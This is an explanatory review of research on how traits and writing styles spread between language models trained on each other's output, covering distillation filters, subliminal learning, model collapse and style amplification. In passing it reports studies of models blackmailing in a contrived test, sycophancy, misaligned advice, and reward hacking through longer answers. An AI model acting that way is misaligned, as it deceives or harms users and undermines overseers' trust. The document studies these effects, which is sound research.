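Developers might try to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the training examples that show it. One researcher tested this with distress, which Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express when people repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. He collected Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, used another model to remove the 1,011 that showed any negative emotion, and trained the Qwen3.5-9B base model on the rest.

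The trained Qwen still expressed more distress than a copy trained on a Llama model's answers. Its average score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. Removing nearly twice as many answers lowered that average only to 0.63. Both scores are low and come mostly from mild expressions, but some of Qwen's responses were extreme, including a complaint that it was losing its mind.

When the researcher also removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models, Qwen stopped calling itself Gemma, but its answers still expressed just as much distress. Qwen was therefore not simply identifying as Gemma and imitating what it had already learned about Gemma. This suggests that a student model can pick up a teacher model's manner without identifying itself as the teacher.

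Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found a more mixed pattern in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers repeatedly trained its base model on the same 10,000 prompts, each time with answers from a different source, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro or Kimi K2.5. They measured three traits: distress, doubting that the year was really 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test.

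Blackmail and doubts about the date varied with the teacher, but distress depended very little on which teacher wrote the answers and more on the base model. After training on the same prompts and answers, Gemini showed more distress than OLMo. This is some evidence that the trait began in pretraining, although the two base models differ in many other ways. The teacher did make a difference in the Gemma experiment, but the studies used different teachers and students, so the results need not conflict.

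Deleting the obvious examples again had little effect. Gemini still doubted the year after the researchers removed the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. When they instead kept those prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with another model's, the doubts went away. Deletion leaves the student to infer the missing behaviour from the teacher's other answers, while replacement shows it a different behaviour. If a habit as specific as doubting the date can spread through unrelated answers, a writing style present in nearly every answer should spread at least as easily.

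### Subliminal learning needs a shared starting point

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that has no apparent connection with the trait. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then preferred owls too. According to Nature Asia, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and found that it also works when the teacher writes code and that it can transmit harmful behaviour.

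According to Anthropic's summary, the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. Scientific American compares the two models to networks of connected strings. Pulling one string in the student towards its position in the teacher also pulls the others closer to theirs, but only if the networks start out very similar.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same internal weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J be a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J d. One small training step that makes the student imitate those outputs changes its weights by:

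student's change = η × Jᵀ J d

Here η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is the matrix J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the step points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · (student's change) = η × ‖J d‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whether the text consists of numbers, code or poems. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts with different weights, because its J is different.

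Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation of how the trait passes from teacher to student. In two open models, they found that instructing the teacher to love owls had almost the same effect as adding one fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. They conclude that the student learns this vector from the teacher's outputs. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, however, told Scientific American that the filtering of the original number sequences may have missed meaningful references to the trait.

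Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain how ChatGPT's style would reach a model that another company pretrained from scratch, because the two models don't share a base model. It could matter when a company fine-tunes several versions of one model on each other's answers. But subliminal learning isn't needed to explain how the stock style spreads, since its phrases and layout are visible in the text and any student model can learn them directly.

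### The missing pretraining experiment

Nearly all of these studies fine-tuned a finished model on one teacher's answers, so they are good evidence about distillation during post-training. Web contamination differs because pretraining mixes text from many assistants with trillions of tokens of other writing, and the model sees most of it long before it learns to chat. Fine-tuning on a thousand answers may have an effect that the same answers would not have if they were scattered through a web crawl.

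The most direct test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on different shares of model-written text and measure their style. No published experiment appears to have done this. Kang and colleagues did something close to the pretraining step. They trained about 600 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, on mixtures in which 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the text was synthetic. But they studied how efficiently models learn from such text, so their results do not show which mixtures produce the stock style. Their smallest non-zero share, 33%, is also far above most plausible levels of accidental contamination.

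*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI used to pretrain 6.9-billion-parameter models and found that it affected how the models behaved as assistants. The study did not measure their writing style.

The nine base models in the identity experiment provide the closest evidence about pretraining and style. Their training data contained different amounts of chatbot text, and the newer models more readily connected a style with a name. But part of the apparent effect of newer data could come from model size or from instruction data added late in pretraining. OLMo-3-32B, for example, showed a stronger effect than its smaller counterpart.

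## Does repeated training on model output make models collapse?

Researchers have often trained series of models in which each learns from the previous one's output. They usually wanted to know whether the models get worse, not how they write. Under some conditions they do get worse, and much of the debate since 2024 has been about whether those conditions resemble how developers train models.

### The experiment that started the debate

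In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and so on.

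When the researchers kept none of the original articles in the training data, the models' perplexity (a measure of their uncertainty) on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28. Performance fell only slightly when they included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training data, so the best-known evidence for model collapse already pointed to a remedy.

Rare content disappeared first. With each generation, more of the output was text to which the first model would have assigned high probability. The later models also made mistakes the first model would almost never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content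 early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

They generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation instead of picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. If 60% of stories call the dog Max and 40% call it Bella, a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly could still call it Max every time. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, point out that methods like beam search over-represent common text even when the model itself is perfect. The next model then learns from the skewed sample.

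### A bell curve that shrinks

Collapse can happen without beam search or even a language model. For example, it can happen when we draw n samples from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of spread), fit a new bell curve to those samples, and repeat the process with n samples from each new curve.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄:

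s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] ÷ n

If we measured the distances from the true mean μ instead, the expected result would be σ². But x̄ is the point that makes the sum as small as possible, and using it lowers the result by (x̄ − μ)², which is σ²/n on average. Therefore:

expected s² = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With 100 samples the factor is 0.99, so the expected variance halves in about 69 rounds. With a million samples, halving it would take about 693,000 rounds.

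Now suppose that we keep all the earlier samples. At round t the pool contains t batches, and the newest makes up only 1/t of it. The new batch therefore moves the pool's mean only 1/t as far as it would move the mean if it were the whole dataset. The variance lost is the square of that movement, so the factor becomes:

factor at round t = 1 − 1/(n t²)

The losses now shrink so quickly that they never add up to much. Multiplying all the factors together for n = 100 gives 0.984, so more than 98% of the variance survives for ever. The table gives the expected variance as a share of the original:

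| Rounds | Each batch replaces the last | All batches kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 69 | 50% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the shrinkage in the middle column on average. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with this correction, the variance falls to zero with probability 1 if the sample size is fixed, because the random changes multiply. If the variance grows by half in one round and falls by half in the next, the average factor is 1, but only 75% of the variance is left. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink.

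Averaging across runs also makes the uncorrected version look better than it is. With 100 samples, the variance in a typical run halves in about 34 rounds, twice as fast as the average across runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, since nobody can afford to train many series of large models and average them.

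Something similar happens with text, though it consists of separate items rather than points on a curve. If one recipe in a thousand uses quinces, a random sample of a thousand recipes has a 37% chance of containing none. If the sample has none, a model that copied its frequencies would never produce a quince recipe again. Real language models are less prone to this loss because they rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero.

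Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate how long this copying process takes to reach total collapse, when only one item is left. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (variety) of the original distribution. For datasets the size of those used to train language models, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items would disappear much sooner, however, so the result is reassuring only about total collapse.

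### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gwern argued early on that collapse won't happen, partly because developers don't throw away all the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, they had the latest model write a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment they replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in the other they kept both. They started each round with an untrained model, as a developer would when pretraining a new base model.

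The models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which each replacement set consisted entirely of new model-written stories but grew as fast as the accumulated collection. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so having more text doesn't explain the whole difference.

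Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error after the first round, the expected errors after t rounds are:

- Replacing: c × t
- Accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds (π²/6)c, or about 1.645c, however many rounds follow. As with the bell curve, this is because the noise from round t affects only 1/t of the pool, so after squaring it adds c/t² to the error.

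Accumulation worked less well for images. In a series of models trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The later models still produced men and women but seemed to have stopped producing glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs were still in the training pool.

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share of the pool approaches zero. But they also construct cases that break some of these assumptions, where collapse can be arbitrarily fast even though the original data remains in the pool. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data collapse when the synthetic share exceeds a threshold that depends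 on the task.

Developers can't train on everything ever written, so they choose a sample, and older human text could make up less of that sample as the web grows. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test loss appears to level off when each new model trains on a limited sample of an accumulating pool, but nobody had proved this when they wrote. This case lies between the two columns of the table above and is probably the closest to real pretraining.

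Companies also train models on the output of other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that collapse depends on whether a model receives data from an unstable source. A model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the model that generated the data has a stable source. By this reasoning, distillation from a single well-trained model is not enough to cause collapse.

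### Changed scaling laws and "strong" collapse

Models can also keep improving but do so more slowly than they would have with human text. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add data or make the model larger. A common one for data is:

loss = B ÷ D^β + E

D is the amount of training data, and B and β determine how quickly the loss falls as D grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how much data the developer adds.

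In *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied synthetic text that lacks the rare part of the original distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no amount of purely synthetic data can restore the original scaling law, but enough real data can prevent the damage. For example, if model-written cookbooks never mention quinces, adding more of them won't teach a model about quinces.

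According to Kang and colleagues, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a second paper from Dohmatob and others, reports that training data that is only 1% synthetic can cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The theory predicts that larger models may reduce the problem but won't eliminate it. Keeping most of the human text would therefore not fully prevent collapse.

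This can be consistent with the accumulation results because "collapse" is defined differently in each case. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing from round to round. In the "strong" version, the error stays above what the same model would have reached with real data alone, even if it stops growing. The same models can therefore avoid the first kind of collapse and still show the second, although a permanent gap matters only if it is large.

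### Eight meanings of one word

Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of collapse, many of them never stated openly. They fall into three groups:

- The error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or rises without limit.
- The output loses nearly all its variety, loses rare content, loses or blurs together common kinds of content, or includes things that never occur in real data.
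- More training data helps less than it used to.

Whether the same experiment counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in an early version of the Wikipedia experiment. The error settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so it wasn't growing without limit, but the later models were producing text that the first model would never have written.

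Schaeffer and colleagues weighted the published results by how realistic they considered the conditions. They predict that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep old text, add new data and improve data quality. They expect models to lose some rare content, and perhaps whole kinds of content, but don't know how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their paper is not an independent assessment of that side of the dispute. Their distinction between overall error and lost variety is still useful, even if their forecast is wrong.

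### What one round does at a larger scale

The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. The best large test of synthetic pretraining data comes from Kang and colleagues, who trained over 1,000 models in all. These are their main findings for models with a billion parameters, compared with training on web text alone:

| Training text | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Rephrased web pages only | No faster |
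| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbook-style text only | Notably higher loss |
| One third textbook-style, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook-style, one third web | Higher loss |

These results count against the claim that all synthetic text does harm. Kang and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to their results to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. This estimate was lower for nearly every mixture with synthetic text than for web text alone. But the textbook results look closer to what the collapse papers predict. One likely reason is that only the rephrased pages take their content from people.

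The comparison probably overstates the benefit of synthetic text. The web pages came from Common Crawl without quality filtering, so rephrasing also cleaned up a lot of bad writing. Developers who already filter their web text carefully might gain less. The study also covers only one round, in which a model rewrote web pages and new models trained on the result. It can't show what would happen if each generation of models rewrote the pages for the next.

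Kang and colleagues also found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower distribution of words than the web text. This means some of the mixtures that reduced the loss had a less varied vocabulary, so a lower loss does not show that variety was preserved.

### What the 2026 prevention results prove

Caswell reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* (Tom's Guide, June 2026) that tiny amounts of human data may be enough to prevent collapse. A French report from the same month, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?*, cites Physical Review Letters as its source. The underlying research is very probably *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which contains a proof for exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models.

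A coin biased towards heads is the simplest example. Suppose it lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A second coin is made to land heads 60% of the time and tossed 100 times, then a third is made to match the second's result, and so on. The share of heads stays the same on average, but it drifts randomly from round to round. Once a round produces all heads or all tails, every later coin can only repeat that result. Starting from the 60% coin, the process has a 60% chance of ending in all heads and a 40% chance of ending in all tails. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that models in this class always get stuck in some such state if they learn only from their own data by maximum likelihood.

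If each round also includes one toss of the original coin, the process can't stay at all heads forever, because the original coin will eventually land tails. One outside data point per round can be enough to prevent collapse, even if the model generates millions of its own. A built-in preference for moderate parameter values can also prevent collapse, but not for every model. In one of the paper's examples, this preference failed but a little outside data worked.

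Escaping collapse in this sense is much weaker than staying accurate. With m outside data points per round, the long-run probability of ending up near a particular model is:

probability ∝ exp(−2m × KL(truth ‖ model))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model is from the true distribution. For a coin whose true share of heads is 60%, the formula implies that the model's share also averages 60% in the long run, but with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points when m = 1. The model might produce 35% heads at one point and 90% much later. With ten outside tosses per round, the standard deviation would still be about 11 points. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the models in their proof. The result doesn't establish a minimum amount of human text that would keep a chatbot from collapsing.

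The September news article, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), described a training method called truncated cross-entropy from a paper in npj Artificial Intelligence. The method and the headline figure match those in *ForTIFAI*, an experimental study rather than a proof.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a model tends to be unusually confident about text it wrote itself. They therefore made training ignore every token to which the model already gave a probability above 0.9:

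- If p ≤ 0.9, the loss for the token is −log p.
- If p > 0.9, the loss is zero.

They tested this on two models with about a billion parameters each, over six stages. After each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole dataset, and the researchers added new human text. The human-written share fell from all of the data to about a sixth. At the end, on a dataset of encyclopedia articles, everyday reasoning and arithmetic, the Llama model scored 55.5% on average with the new method and 52.9% with ordinary training. The Gemma model scored 50.8% and 50.0%.

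The news report said the method allowed 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. That figure is based on how long the Llama model could keep training on regenerated text before its accuracy on facts from the oldest batch fell below 75% (guessing would score 50%). The paper's conclusion gives 1.7 instead. With either figure, the method delayed the loss of facts but did not stop it.

Another remedy is to check or correct synthetic text before training, which prevented collapse in research cited by *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026). The paper also cites a 2026 finding that biased selection of which outputs to keep can speed up collapse.

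### How a model can avoid collapse and still change its voice

Nearly all these studies evaluate models by how well they predict real data or answer questions. A model could do well on both even if its default writing style changed completely.

Suppose that human writing makes up a share α of the training text and that earlier models wrote the rest. A model that learns the mixture perfectly gives any passage x the probability:

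P(x) = α × P_human(x) + (1 − α) × P_model(x)

The last term can't be negative, so P(x) is at least α × P_human(x). The penalty for predicting a whole human-written passage, −log P(x), is therefore at most −log α higher than for a perfect model of human text alone. If only 10% of the training text is human, the penalty for the passage is at most 2.3 higher. For an article of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0023 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.05, whereas perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment rose to 28.

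But when nothing in the prompt suggests a human author, this model writes like its predecessors 90% of the time. The test barely detects the change because the model predicts each token of a real article from the real text before it. After a few sentences, that text is strong evidence that a person wrote the article, and the model predicts the rest accordingly.

Rare facts can survive in the same way. The model might mention quinces a tenth as often when it writes unprompted, but it would still draw on what people have written about them when asked. The fact test in *ForTIFAI* also largely misses changes in style, because the model doesn't write anything. The test only checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true or the false ending of a passage.

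Real models have limited capacity and see rare passages only a few times, so they would lose more than this ideal one. The calculation still supports Gwern's "just another style" argument, but only about what a model can write. The share of each style in the training text can change enormously, and the model's default style with it, while the model can still write both.

In the accumulation experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their original, "real" data. A series of models that perfectly reproduced the GPT models' storytelling style in every generation would therefore have counted as a complete success.

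## When does a loop amplify a style, and when does it only pass it on?

A writing style can pass from one generation of models to the next even when the models keep their knowledge. Whether the style gets stronger depends mostly on how people and companies choose the training text for each generation. A habit tends to stay about as common as it was if they use the old model's output unfiltered, but it grows if they favour outputs that show it, even if that preference is slight and they don't notice it.

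### The arithmetic of copying and selection

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain the phrase "a rich tapestry", and a developer trains the next model on a million of those answers. If the new model matches the frequencies in its training data, about 2% of its answers will contain the phrase too. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves this for a very simple model that draws each word independently according to how common it is. A word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, and its actual share changes only by chance. Chance can eliminate rare forms, as in model collapse, but in a million answers it typically changes a 2% share by only about 0.014 percentage points.

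Now suppose that the developer is 1.5 times as likely to keep an answer if it contains the phrase. Perhaps raters like the sound of it, or perhaps it tends to occur in longer answers. Of 1,000 answers, 20 contain the phrase. If the developer keeps 45% of those and 30% of the other 980, the next model trains on 9 answers with the phrase and 294 without it, so the share rises from 2% to 3% in one round. In general, if p is the old share and s is how many times as often the developer keeps answers with the phrase:

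new share = s × p ÷ (s × p + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds by s. With s = 1.5, ten rounds multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so odds of 2 to 98 become roughly 115 to 98.

| Rounds | Developer keeps everything | Developer keeps the phrase 1.5 times as often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 2% | 54% |
| 15 | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 2% | 99% |

Developers also add human text. If human text makes up a share h of each round's data, and 2% of it contains the phrase, the rule becomes:

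new share = h × 2% + (1 − h) × s × p ÷ (s × p + 1 − p)

The phrase then stops growing at the level where selection and the human text balance. If half of the data is human, that level is only 3.8%. For other mixtures, with s still at 1.5:

| Human share of each round's data | Level at which the phrase settles |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 33% | 12% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 10% | 71% |
| None | 100% |

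The jump in the middle of the table occurs because (1 − h) × s passes 1. While the phrase is rare, the selected text multiplies its share by about this number each round. If the number is below 1, the phrase settles not far above its human rate, and if it is above 1, the phrase spreads until it is common. With stronger selection, it takes more human text to keep the phrase rare. If the developer kept answers with the phrase three times as often as answers without it, the phrase would settle at 28% even if half of the data were human.

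The calculation also assumes that the phrase's rate in human text stays at 2%. That rate would change if people picked up the phrase from chatbots, or if a model wrote some of the web pages counted as human text.

### Selection that nobody intends

A developer who keeps every answer can still select by accident through the settings used to generate text, as Shumailov and colleagues probably did with beam search. At a temperature of 0.8, a common setting, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model has learned to choose the first of two ways to continue a sentence 60% of the time, it will write that one about 62% of the time. The next model learns the 62% share and writes the first option even more often. After ten rounds, the share is about 98%, although nobody has expressed a preference. The same setting makes rare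 options rarer, and would cut a 2% share to less than 0.8% in the first round. A stock phrase could therefore become more common where it is already the most likely choice and disappear elsewhere.

Models also learn some patterns more easily than others. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare this to people learning an artificial language from one another in a chain, where irregular forms tend to die out. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations, restarting each time from the original model and training it on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. Regular verb forms became more common in English, German and Turkish, even when the researchers kept all the text. They generated the text at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens, so those settings may have caused part of the increase.

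Guo and colleagues also compared two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One chose at random, and the other, a quality filter, kept the passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. When they kept every passage, this consistency rose for about three generations and then fell. Only the quality filter sustained it. Filtering is therefore not harmful in itself. Riis's theoretical work similarly concludes that publishing whatever is already typical makes text shallower, while rewarding quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer structure.

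### Training towards the curator's taste

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result about selection. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets users pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains only pictures that users picked.

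In their mathematical model, every output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much curators like it. A curator looks at K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), and the next model trains on the picks. If K is very large, the next model's probability for each output is:

P_next(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)) ÷ (average of exp(r) over the model's outputs)

The worked example is the special case in which exp(r) is 1.5 for answers with the phrase and 1 for the rest. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others, and rises faster when the rewards vary more. In the end, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could have produced.

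Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. If curators selected answers only for having a heading, every answer would eventually have one, but the answers would otherwise vary as much as those with headings did at the start. Selection can therefore make one feature of style universal without causing mode collapse in everything else.

The result also means that when K is very large, t rounds of training on curated output have the same effect as a single round of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t for departing from the first model. People who choose which of a chatbot's drafts to post online may therefore be weakly optimising later models for their preferences without knowing it.

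The proof makes the strong assumptions that every model fits its data perfectly, data is unlimited, and the curators share one taste that never changes. The result also depends on how many answers a curator chooses between. Suppose a curator sees only two at a time and prefers one with the phrase by 60 to 40, the same 1.5-to-1 preference as before. An answer with the phrase wins 60% of its comparisons, compared with about 50% for a typical answer, so the phrase's share grows by only a fifth per round at first. After ten rounds, the phrase appears in 11% of answers instead of 54%.

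Ferbach and colleagues also analysed the case where developers add real data each round. Curators' average reward still ends up higher than in the real data, but the model stays within a fixed distance of that data if the curated share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs curators choose from. This limit makes sense because choosing one of K outputs can multiply a form's share by at most K. Midjourney offers four pictures, so the guarantee would cover curated shares below 25%.

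The experiments used toy data and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Rewarding pictures that looked like airplanes produced a model that made almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Raters' taste for thoroughness could favour headings in the same indirect way. When two thirds of the data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal.

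### Later tests of the curation result

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reproduced the increase in airplane images under honest curation. It also tested curators who deliberately chose badly, and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from them.

People's tastes may also change as they get used to what models produce. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this to the theory by letting the curators' taste drift towards the model's average output. When they trained only on curated pictures and the initial taste was for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial taste was for cats, the model came to produce mostly cats. Because the outcome depended on the initial taste, an accidental feature of the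 first popular chatbot could become permanent in the same way.

With 90% real pictures in each round, the classes stayed close to equal whichever taste the curators began with. Using 50% real pictures only partly protected the balance, as frogs, horses, ships and trucks fell from about 10% each to between 6% and 8%. The formal guarantee that all starting points lead to the same result requires a far smaller curated share than these experiments suggest is necessary. With the strength of preference that Wei and colleagues used, that share would have to be below one in ten billion. They acknowledge that the guarantee rests on worst-case constants.

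Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two image models that trained on each other's output. One model's curators preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Adding more curated pictures for the warm model usually made it warmer, but when enough of its data came from the cool model, adding them made it less warm. Conflicting tastes can therefore weaken or reverse the effect of curation. By the same logic, companies whose raters all like the same tidy answers would push one another's models toward that style.

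Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures. Wei and colleagues also ran their loop on GPT-2 with news articles, but they selected for topic rather than style. Zhang and colleagues had two small Qwen models learn from each other's text, one summarising and one paraphrasing, and the scores on their main tasks barely changed. The closest evidence on writing style concerns length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that answers get longer over successive rounds of training, as the selection model predicts, given that raters prefer longer answers.

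### Seven traits and three kinds of training

If selection is what makes a habit grow, a loop without it should mostly leave the habit alone. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this on language models. "Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing. They first trained a model to show one of seven traits:

- Bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
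- Luck, a superstitious optimism
- Sycophancy
- Hopelessness
- Misanthropy
- Misalignment, shown for example in reckless financial advice
- Pessimism about NVIDIA's shares

Roe and colleagues then had the first trained model write new training data, trained the next model on it, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

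They tried three kinds of training. Two of them restarted from the original model every cycle, so only the text carried the trait forward. In supervised fine-tuning, chat models learned from the previous model's answers to people asking for advice. In document training, base models learned from free-form documents, a rough imitation of pretraining on web text.

Amplification was rare under these conditions. In the document experiments, which covered three traits and four models, it appeared in only 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. In fine-tuning, it depended on tiny details. The luck trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated some runs that had shown growth, changing only the random numbers, the growth returned in none of ten repeats for luck and five of ten for sycophancy. With several hundred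 or more examples per cycle, traits usually held steady, in one case for 20 cycles.

Decay would follow if each new model learned slightly less of the trait than its predecessor had. If each model picks up 90% of the difference between its predecessor and the original model, only about 35% of the initial difference is left after ten cycles. The original model then pulls each generation back toward itself, as the human text did in the earlier calculation.

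Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model. When they kept training the same model from cycle to cycle, luck and bliss kept growing in many runs, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. One combination of settings still produced some, but that growth stopped after the second cycle.

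Restarting from the original model each round keeps the style from building up, because each new model learns to prefer its predecessor's answers and ends up about where its predecessor was. A model that is never reset starts where its predecessor finished and moves further in the same direction.

Companies also restart when they pretrain a new base model from scratch, so these results count against the idea that the stock style must get stronger every generation. But no rater in these experiments chose the answers that showed a trait most strongly. If raters had done that in every cycle, the formula from Ferbach and colleagues predicts that the trait would have grown even with restarts, because the selection is in the data.

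When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent. One luck model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and a misaligned model repeated short insults. Roe and colleagues suggest that this incoherence makes runaway traits easy to notice. Under preference optimisation, however, coherence scores often stayed high while sentences became very short. The stock style might also grow without losing coherence, since raters value the organisation that is part of it.

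The stock assistant style was not one of the seven traits. Sycophancy is probably the closest, though Roe and colleagues do say companies should watch for exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging, because raters may reward them. The experiments were also very small. Most cycles used between a few dozen and a thousand examples, and the evaluation had 12 questions per trait. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds at the scale of pretraining.

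Two other studies found that bias grows more readily. Roe and colleagues report that *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, proved that a model's initial biases must grow under certain kinds of repeated training, and confirmed this for answer length using preference optimisation. That fits the results above, but Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* is harder to reconcile with them. In that study, GPT-2 became more politically skewed, mainly to the right, with each cycle of training on its own news articles. Accumulating old data did not stop the skew from growing, even when it kept model collapse under control. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than the models Roe and colleagues used, and political slant differs from the traits they studied, so it isn't clear what accounts for the disagreement.

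### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the best-documented case of a growing habit in a commercial chatbot, in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it began checking for verbal tics after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was too familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially worried at the time. It did not publish the starting rates, so "goblin" could still have been rare after the increase.

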